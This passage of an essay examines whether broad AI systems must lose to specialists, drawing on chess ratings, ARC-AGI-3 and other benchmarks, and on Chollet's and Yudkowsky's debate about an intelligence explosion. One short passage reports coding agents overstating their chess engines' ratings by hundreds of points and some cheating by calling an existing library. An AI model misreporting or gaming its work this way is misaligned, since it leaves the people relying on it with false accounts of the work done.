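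One observer's library may contain many chess games and another's a lot of music. The first observer's ideal predictor will probably have lower loss on new chess games, and the second's will probably have lower loss on new melodies. Someone with both collections would do at least as well as either, up to a constant, so more information never lowers the ceiling by much. But which of the two original observers has the higher ceiling depends on how much chess and how much music they have to predict.

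## Whether a broad system must lose to specialists

An ideal predictor with unlimited computing time loses almost nothing by having both chess games and melodies in its library. Real systems have limited memory and computing time, so a system that covers many tasks has less of both for each one. If this makes it much worse at each task than a specialist, different specialists lead under different weights, as A, B and C did with board games and ball games. If the loss is small, a system like agent D can stay near the top whatever the weights.

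### The finite-budget argument

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite energy can't cover an infinite number of tasks, and they present this as another way of framing the no free lunch theorems. But it is a separate claim about resources, since the theorems hold even for a system with unlimited energy, memory and computing time.

The theorems don't imply that a broad system does worse than a specialist on useful tasks. Suppose a data set has 100 items with yes-or-no labels, which allows about 10^30 labelings. After seeing enough labels, a learner might predict the rest perfectly for a thousand families of useful rules, with a billion rules in each. Those rules account for 10^12 labelings, fewer than one in 10^18 of the total. Because the learner's accuracy must equal chance when averaged uniformly over all labelings, its accuracy on the other labelings must average below chance, but by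 less than one part in 10^18.

According to the internet forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, the resources behind any general algorithm could probably produce a better algorithm for any single problem, but people who argue this way never specify how much better. In principle the specialist can't be worse, since one could always use the general system for that one task, so the dispute is about how much better the specialist is.

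That size depends partly on how fast returns diminish. Suppose a broad system splits its budget equally among 100 tasks, and the error on a task halves whenever its budget grows tenfold. The broad system then makes four times the error of a specialist that spends the same total budget on one task, for example 4% instead of 1%. But if a hundredth of the budget is enough to do the task perfectly, the broad system loses nothing. The forum post gives the example of arithmetic, where nobody can be right more than 100% of the time, and concludes that a larger budget would let a general system come as close to the specialists as we like. Chess engines haven't reached perfect play. The developers of the leading engine, Stockfish (2026), report that version 19 gained up to 44 rating points on version 18, which means winning about 56% of the points against it.

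The gap also depends on what the tasks have in common. Suppose mastering each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of budget, 90 of which go to skills that all the tasks share. Separate specialists need 10,000 units altogether, while one broad system needs 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090.

A commenter on the post argues that a chess program with a stored table of good opening moves can beat a general game player that uses the same computing time per move. But someone had to work out that table, and a general algorithm could work out its own if it learned the rules long enough before the game. It could not store such a table for every possible game, though.

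### AlphaFold and the difficulty of planning

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Its designers chose the training and architecture for this one problem, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. This shows how much concentrated effort can achieve, but not how much accuracy a system loses by being broad, because AlphaFold competed against other programs for predicting protein structure and nobody compared it with a broad system given the same budget.

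Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of more computing tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect people to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system for work on proteins, but they think the system would still do better if it worked only on proteins.

Their argument about planning concerns computing time. Much of what people mean by "do anything" is choosing a series of actions that leads to a goal. Even in a simple standard format, where each action just makes some facts true and others false, the time needed to solve the hardest problems quickly becomes impractical. This is a good reason not to expect one system to solve every planning problem. A specialist can avoid the hardest cases by restricting the goals and actions it deals with. But a broad system can also use fast methods on the easy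 kinds of problem if it recognizes them, and a specialist would struggle with the hardest kinds too.

They also cite biologists' finding that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* draws the opposite lesson from evolution. The commenter argues that if specialized minds were better at mastering a field, evolution should have filled the available niches with them, yet humans learned chemical engineering and programming. The post's author replied that most animal minds are extremely specialized. Neither observation is much evidence about machines, which aren't limited by the size of a skull or the need to find food.

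### Interference and transfer between tasks

Training one network on several tasks can improve or worsen its performance. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, tasks that share structure can improve performance on one another, while tasks that compete for the same parameters, or push them in opposite directions, cause "negative transfer".

An example shows how both can happen. A baker wants to know how much hotter each of two ovens runs than its dial shows. A single thermometer reading is typically off by 10 degrees, and the baker takes four readings per oven. Averaging each oven's readings separately leaves a typical error of 5 degrees. If the two true answers differ by only 2 degrees, pooling all eight readings into one estimate for both ovens cuts the typical error to 3.7 degrees. If they differ by 20 degrees, pooling raises it to 10.6 degrees.

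More data can reverse the result. With 400 readings per oven, the separate averages are off by about 0.5 degrees and the pooled average by about 1.1, even if the ovens differ by only 2 degrees. A broad system should therefore help most on tasks with little data of their own, and specialists should do better on tasks with plenty.

Some models route each query to a small subset of their parameters, often called experts, instead of sharing all of them across every task. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an acknowledgment that uniform sharing has limits, which seems right. But routing also reduces the computing a broad system needs. A model with 100 experts that uses one per query needs about as much computing per query as a single expert, though it needs a hundred times the storage.

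### General models and dedicated engines at chess

Chess allows a more direct comparison because its players have ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of their games, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several language models play 32 games each against a range of chess engines and estimated their ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess. The general models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. For comparison, they also rated a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, used without searching future moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the network's rating as 2987.

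| Player | Built for | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | Chess only | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | | 2730 |
| Queen | Playing chess and explaining the moves | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General use | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use | 1822 |
| C1-4B | Playing chess and explaining the moves | 514 (lost all its games) |

Leela's 786-point rating lead over Gemini corresponds to winning about 99% of the available points in their games. Leela has 240 million parameters, while Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that the general models have trillions. Engines that also search are stronger still. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, notes that Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, whereas language models rely more on recognizing patterns. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*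 attributes the gap to the models not being built to specialize in games.

But specializing doesn't guarantee success. C1-4B, a language model trained specifically for chess, did far worse than the general models, which are much larger. An eight-billion-parameter model in *ChessArena* (2026) did better, coming close to much larger reasoning models after training on chess. None of the 13 models tested in that paper could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

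Newer general models can play well above that level. A hobby leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released up to November 2026 and rates Maia-1100 at 1628. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 (costing about $0.35 per game), GPT-6 Astra at 1996 ($1.58) and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 ($2.09). OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is rated 1334. Many of these ratings rest on few games, and Gemini 4 Carbon's could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1587 here but 2071 in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, which used different opponents and a different version of the Lichess scale. Still, a rise of about 900 points in 19 months suggests that general models are catching up fast.

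Language models' progress at chess hasn't closely followed their general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, rates 1643 on the leaderboard, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. If skills transferred freely from other tasks to chess, three years of progress should have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead.

Chess probably shows specialists at their best. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play itself as many times as its computing budget allows. But an engine built only for chess scores zero on every other task. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the language models at both chess and Werewolf, a game of conversation and deception that the chess engine Stockfish can't play.

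Some systems fall between broad systems and specialists. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a language model that played chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant better when combined with search. At chess it reached grandmaster level while searching about as many positions as a human player does.

### Choosing a learner automatically

A learning method can be general even if each system it produces is narrow. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing itself and overtook the best engines that used handwritten rules to judge positions. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each.

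Cross-validation, which keeps the learner that does best on held-out data, can make the choice of method automatic too. Goldblum and colleagues consider someone who uses it to choose among 100 million learners, with 20,000 held-out cases. They calculate that the winner's error on new cases will exceed its error on the held-out cases by less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99%. Their own formula gives an even smaller figure:

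√((ln 100,000,000 + ln 100) / (2 × 20,000)) ≈ 0.024

With only one learner to test, the formula gives a margin of 0.011. Testing 100 million candidates instead adds only 1.3 percentage points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Like other guarantees of this kind, the formula assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The chosen learner also can't be better than the best candidate.

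This is strong evidence that a broad system needs little extra data, but it doesn't show that it needs little extra computing. The procedure still requires training all 100 million learners, and Goldblum and colleagues call it impractical. If a fixed amount of computing were split equally, each learner would get a hundred-millionth of it. Dropping learners that do badly after brief training could avoid most of the computing, at the risk of losing a good learner that starts slowly.

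They also tried a method that needed less compute. It combined two image classifiers, a small network that does well on small data sets and a larger transformer that does well on large ones. They averaged the predictions, with a penalty for relying on the transformer so that the mixture used it only where the data justified it. The mixture did well on both small and large data sets, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand, though both had to be trained.

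### General systems that build or call specialists

Queen, the second strongest program in the table, is a small general language model connected to Leela's network. Bhaskar and colleagues first taught the language model to read Leela's internal signals by asking it where the pieces stood and what would be possible up to eight moves later. They then taught it to explain its choice of move. Over seven more rounds, they trained it on its own analyses of the positions one move ahead, using Stockfish to remove mistakes, and its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

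Connecting a specialist to a general model takes work. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave an early version of Queen a written description of the board instead of Leela's signals, it lost all 32 games. It did just as badly when they kept Leela but skipped the training in reading its signals. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses invented numbers to raise this worry. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific ability, each on a scale up to 100, and its power is the product of the three. A mind with abilities of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If combining it with a mind with abilities of 5, 100 and 5 yields only 21, 21 and 5, the result has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone.

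Queen shows that the connection can work much better than that, but with some loss of playing strength. It is rated 290 points below Leela, which would score about 84% against it. A program that only relayed Leela's moves would play as well as Leela, but it couldn't explain them. The general models are ahead in one aspect of explanation, the accurate use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61 out of 5 on this and Queen scored 2.76, although the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself and may have favored its own style.

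General systems can also write their own specialists. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to write chess engines without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, one of which was designed for typesetting documents. The best engines, all written in widely used languages such as C and Rust, reached ratings of about 1900 to 2100. A typical first version in such a language cost an estimated $2 to $30.

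GPT-5.4, one of the models behind these agents, is rated only 1148 on the hobby leaderboard when it plays directly. The rating scales differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents can write programs that play much better than they do. Using an engine can also be cheaper. GPT-5.4 costs at least $0.91 per game, so about 33 games cost as much as a $30 engine, which then costs almost nothing to run.

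The agents overestimated their chess engines' ratings by 200 to about 1,100 points. A few cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing the rules themselves.

With more human guidance, the results can be far stronger. In *Sable 1.6*, Hogarth describes an engine that Claude coded in about a week, rated around 3200 on a scale used for chess engines. Hogarth designed the approach and ran the training and testing.

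Both sides can claim such systems. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them where necessary. They also allow that a single AI could match specialists at folding both proteins and laundry if it "internally recovers specialization". It is hard to think of a result that would count against this position, because a broad system that loses to specialists supports it, and they can describe one that wins as a collection of specialists.

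How an agent works inside doesn't matter to the question of a ceiling. If it does well at many tasks, it scores high under many different weightings, so these systems count in favor of breadth. But a fair comparison has to include what went into the specialists they use. The $2 to $30 for an engine doesn't cover the decades of published work on chess programming that the agents' models had learned from, or the library that some of them called.

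### How to measure the loss from breadth

None of these comparisons holds the total budget fixed. A decisive test would give broad and specialized systems the same budget B, counting data, training, running costs and human design work, and would cover many families of tasks. Let Sᵢ(B) be the best score that a system devoted to family i can reach with the whole budget, Gᵢ(B) the score of one broad system that spends it on all the families, and wᵢ the weight of the family. Then

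loss from breadth = Σ wᵢ × (Sᵢ(B) − Gᵢ(B))

In the earlier example with 100 equally weighted tasks, suppose mastering a task earns 1 and anything less earns 0. With a budget of 1,090, the broad system masters every task, so the loss is 0. If the tasks had nothing in common, it could master only 10, and the loss would be 0.9.

Someone who needs all the tasks done would instead compare the broad system with a team of specialists that share the same total budget. If the tasks share 90% of their skills, a budget of 1,090 is enough for only 10 specialists, and the broad system masters far more tasks than the team. If the tasks have no skills in common, the team and the broad system both master 10 tasks.

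Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 families would also help show whether the loss levels off or keeps growing. The results should include the largest loss on any single family, because an average can hide it. No agent with budget B can score above Σ wᵢSᵢ(B), so the broad system falls below this ceiling by at most that largest loss, however these families are weighted. If that loss were 0.05, for example, no specialist could lead by more than 0.05 under any weighting.

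## What the theorems imply about how far intelligence can exceed the human level

A broad system that performs almost as well as specialists would be close to the ceiling on many sets of tasks, but that ceiling could be just above the human level or far above it. A well-known argument that machines won't get far ahead of humans starts from the no free lunch theorems.

### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

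An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, until machines are far beyond people. Chollet published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" on November 27, 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, answered it passage by passage nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). As quoted there, Chollet's argument has roughly six steps:

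1. By the no free lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. General intelligence therefore doesn't exist, and an algorithm is intelligent only in relation to a specific problem.
2. All known intelligent systems are in fact specialized. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days.
3. Intelligence also needs a suitable body, upbringing and culture. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory.
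4. People with very high IQs don't have correspondingly great achievements or power, so their surroundings must be holding them back.
5. It takes a whole civilization to design an AI smarter than a person, so no single AI will design one smarter than itself.
6. Systems that feed their own growth, such as science, run into bottlenecks and advance at a roughly steady pace.

Only the first step uses the theorems. The other steps are claims about brains, societies and history.

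The first step also doesn't imply a limit on machines. If every possible problem counts equally, machines can't outdo people any more than people can outdo octopuses. If intelligence exists only in relation to a problem, a machine can still be far ahead of people on that problem, as chess engines are at chess.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answers the first step by arguing that the real universe is nothing like the uniform case. His example is a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. The rule assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias.

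The cost of this generality is easy to calculate. The table shows the total log loss, in bits, of three forecasters on 1,000 tosses.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Always says 50% | Always says 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 |
| 730 | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 |

On a uniform average over all sequences, Laplace's rule does about 4 bits worse than always predicting 50%, since nearly all sequences have close to 500 heads. But it does hundreds of bits better if the coin is heavily biased, and it comes within 5 bits of the specialist on the specialist's own coin.

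Yudkowsky orders predictors by generality. The least general is a fixed estimate of 73%, which works for one coin. Laplace's rule is more general because it works for any coin with a steady bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, for which Laplace's rule would only converge to a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program can generate. This order holds only in a world with patterns, but Yudkowsky thinks only such worlds matter here. People can work on the Moon, although nobody evolved there, because they can still infer the future from the past.

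The replies to the other steps don't involve the theorems:

- The part of the brain that controls movement may be unable to adapt to eight arms, or it may just start with a strong expectation of two. Yudkowsky compares the second case to Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the estimate would fall from 0.73 to 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and to 0.08 after 10,000.
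- Human brains are all of nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people reveal little about what other designs could do. No person could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the world's best players. The program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.
- World economic output has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, because people find ways around them.

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't equally rule out humans being much smarter than chimpanzees, which have bodies, surroundings and specialized brains too.

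This refutes the first step. Most of the rest of Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet's conclusions don't follow, as he intended, but doesn't establish how far intelligence can exceed the human level. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the idea that the best human work on a problem is always close to the limit. But a program can practice Go by playing itself, whereas testing a drug takes years however intelligent the tester is. The coin example is also about prediction, where a wrong assumption adds a few bits of loss. Leike and Hutter's results show that a wrong assumption can make an agent miss nearly all the reward it could have earned.

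### How headroom depends on the weights

Suppose there are two types of task. Humans score 0.95 on the first, where the highest possible score is 1.0, and 0.30 on the second, where the highest possible score is 0.9. Suppose also that a single agent could reach both maximums.

| Weight on the first type | Human score | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.99 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.325 |
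| 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.91 | 0.545 |

The headroom in the last row is five times that in the first, even though the people and machines are the same in every row. If w is the weight on the first type, the headroom is 0.60 − 0.55w. It ranges from 0.05 to 0.60, and is never zero because humans are below the limit on both types.

A wider choice of tasks can increase the headroom above the human level without making it more interesting. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* points out that even Einstein would score low on a measure that counted all problems, because most of them are like picking out the pixels of the same color on a television screen. A simple program does that perfectly, so the headroom is enormous, but nobody needs the answers. A uniform average, as in Hibbard's result, would leave no headroom.

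A small lead in score can also understate a machine's advantage. On the first type of task, a machine that scores 0.999 is only 0.049 ahead of people, but it makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes. For a surgeon or a bank, that reduction in mistakes might matter more than a large lead on the second type.

### Comparisons that no reweighting can reverse

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. If agent A does at least as well as agent B on every task, then

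score of A − score of B = Σ wᵢ × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) ≥ 0

because no term in the sum is negative. A is never ranked lower, and it is ranked strictly higher if it does better on any task that has positive weight. In such a case A is said to dominate B. The converse also holds. If B does better on even one task, putting enough weight on that task puts B ahead.

*FlowBench* (2026) is a real comparison that comes close to this. It tests spatial judgment by asking where objects are relative to one another, and some of the answers change after a movement.

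| | Humans | Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| Thresholds, such as how many objects are near | 71.3% | 80.6% | 85.6% |

GPT-6 Astra is 7.0 to 14.3 percentage points ahead of the humans, and Claude Fable 5.1 is 2.3 to 9.3 points ahead, depending on how the two types are weighted. These margins are rough because the humans and the models answered different subsets of the questions. They are also averages over many questions, so people could still be better at some of them.

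It is unrealistic to expect a machine to do at least as well as humans on every task in a long list. Over all computable environments it is impossible, since Leike and Hutter showed that every policy does best in some environment. But a machine can come close enough for practical purposes. In the example with two types of task, suppose a machine scores 0.93 on the first and 0.80 on the second. Humans are still better at the first, but they lead overall only if it has more than 96% of the weight. Anyone who claims that humans are still ahead overall would have to justify giving the first type that much weight.

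### Tests that rank people and machines differently

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet helped design, consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March, while humans could solve every game.

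These two figures measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of the ten solved it completely. So the claim that humans solve 100% means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person may well fail many of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that testers had one attempt and the same information as the machines.

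A model's score on a level is the human baseline divided by the model's number of moves, squared. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished the level, or the higher of the middle two if an even number finished. A model that takes 100 moves against a baseline of 10 scores 1%. Beating the baseline by more than a small margin doesn't raise the score further, and no game can count for more than 100%. A model that needs half as many moves as people on every level gets the same 100% as one that matches them, so the test can show that machines have matched people but not how far they could exceed them.

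The result also depends heavily on what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it selects. It reached 99.9% in a setup that preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, and it used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November with the same kind of memory.

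OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it did badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so retaining the model's reasoning seems fairer when comparing it with them.

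Other kinds of help are harder to justify. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that scored 0% on two games without help. When it was given a strategy that researchers had written for such games, it scored 97.1% on one and still 0% on the other. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the researchers.

Models look less capable when tested on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across variants and repeated tries, though all five scored 100% when one success per family was enough. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering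 92.4% of families consistently right, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

Leading models' failure rate of about one in seven on this test does not generalize to all easy tasks, because each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test therefore leaves out the easy questions that all five reliably got right. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives them far more weight than they have in ordinary use. The strict rule also needs a human comparison, because a person who randomly slips on 3% of easy questions would get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

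The ranking of the leading models also changes with the test. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is first in the overall index and beats GPT-6.2 Astra in physics reasoning and factual knowledge, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in building 3D scenes (1318 points to 1271) and robotics (79 to 75). Because neither model leads on every test, their overall order depends on the weights in the index.

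*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes from such unevenness that any single-number measure of general intelligence would be arbitrary. The paper also argues that an odd mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Both points seem right, but one system can still rank above another under every, or nearly every, weighting of a stated list of tasks.

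### Whether people lead on fewer tasks than before

New tests are a poor guide to how many tasks people do better than machines, because test designers look for tasks that machines still fail. ARC Prize describes its series of tests as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and builds a harder version when models catch up. People would start far ahead on each new version even if the tasks they do better were becoming very rare.

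How fast machines catch up is more informative. On the first ARC test, from 2019, the winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20%, and the best entry four years later scored 53.5%. On the second test, the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in one year. On the third, the best model's score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months in ARC Prize's own setup, and to 99.9% with better memory.

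Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from an earlier version, used the correct color for each number without being told the code. The designers infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Such practice raises test scores more than the ability to learn something new.

Tasks with checkable answers also differ from other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to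 measure as they improve.

People are therefore losing their lead quickly on short tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain whether they are losing it as quickly on long and open-ended work, partly because nobody has good scores for people or machines on that work. A measure of what people care about could easily give the two groups of tasks very different weights.

### Self-improvement as a search over programs

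In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an interview from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet says the idea behind an intelligence explosion is that building AI is itself a problem, so an AI that solves problems in general could solve that one too, perhaps better than people can. Self-improvement is then a search over the programs that could replace the current one, with each program valued by how good it would be, for instance at AI research.

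The theorem for optimizers covers an AI's search for a better successor program if one averages uniformly over every way of assigning values to programs. A brilliant AI would then find a better successor no faster than one that picked programs at random. But most of these assignments are absurd, because renaming a variable could completely change a program's value.

Excluding such cases breaks the tie between search algorithms. Suppose programs p and q differ only in the name of a variable, so they always have the same value, while r is a different program. If each value is 0 or 1, four assignments remain for p, q and r: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Testing p and then r finds a 1 in three of them, while testing p and then q finds a 1 in only two. An AI that understands what the programs do can therefore search better than one that doesn't.

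This shows that intelligence helps, but not how much. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by applying its improved abilities to AI design. As a simple model, suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each one makes the AI 1.5 times as fast at research. If each improvement is also 1.2 times as hard to find as the last, the time per step shrinks by a fifth. Ten steps take about four and a half years, and any number of further steps would take less than seven months altogether. If each improvement is instead twice as hard to find as the last, each step takes a third longer than the one before, and ten steps take about 50 years. If difficulty grows exactly as fast as ability, progress is steady, which is the pattern Chollet sees in science.

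The theorems don't supply either factor. Yudkowsky argues from evolution that brains would not have kept growing over the last few million years of human ancestry unless larger ones had brought increasing returns. This is suggestive evidence, but the returns were in survival and offspring, and software may behave differently.

The no free lunch theorems count tests, not computing time, so they don't rule out an AI improving itself by rewriting its code to run ten times faster. But rewriting its code can't give it facts about the world that were in neither its code nor its data. To learn those, it needs observations and experiments, which can take a long time however fast it thinks.

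The search also needs a test of which program is better, and any such test gives some tasks more weight than others. An AI that tests its successors on mathematics and code will select for skill at those tasks. Whether the selected successors are also better at diplomacy depends on how much diplomacy has in common with mathematics and code.

### What would settle the size of the headroom

The first requirement is a list of tasks with weights that people fix before they see the results. The second is a human score on the same tasks. The headroom then lies between two limits:

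best machine score − human score ≤ headroom ≤ proven maximum − human score

On the second type of task in the earlier example, people scored 0.30 and the maximum was 0.9. If the best machine so far scores 0.7, the most that machines can outscore people is between 0.4 and 0.6. This range narrows when someone builds a better machine, which raises the lower limit, or proves a tighter bound, which reduces the upper one.

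Sometimes a proof alone settles how far an agent could exceed human performance. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and each toss is independent, nobody can expect to predict more than 73% of tosses correctly, and a person can match that rate by always guessing heads. For most valuable work, nobody knows of a maximum below a perfect score. It would help a great deal to know how much of the error in medical diagnosis or economic forecasting comes from missing information and how much from poor use of available information, because an agent with the same data could reduce only the second kind.

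Tests would also have to keep giving higher scores for performance above the human level, which *ARC-AGI-3* does only slightly. For questions people can't answer, *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes sequence puzzles whose correct continuation follows from the shortest description under a language model. In one puzzle, each term is the name of a month reversed, cut to three letters and numbered, so that March becomes "hcr3". The best description takes 128.3 bits, and the puzzle qualifies only if every rival rule takes more than 148.9. A test built this way can include questions that no person can solve. But the lengths are computed with one model, Qwen3-14B, and a different rule might be shortest under another, so the old problem of choosing a universal machine remains.

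Events can settle other questions. A forecaster can give probabilities for next year's harvests, elections or drug trials, and anyone can calculate the log loss a year later, whether or not a person could have done as well. Repeating this every year with the same kinds of question, weighted the same way, and a new group of human forecasters would show whether the machines' lead was still growing or had begun to level off.
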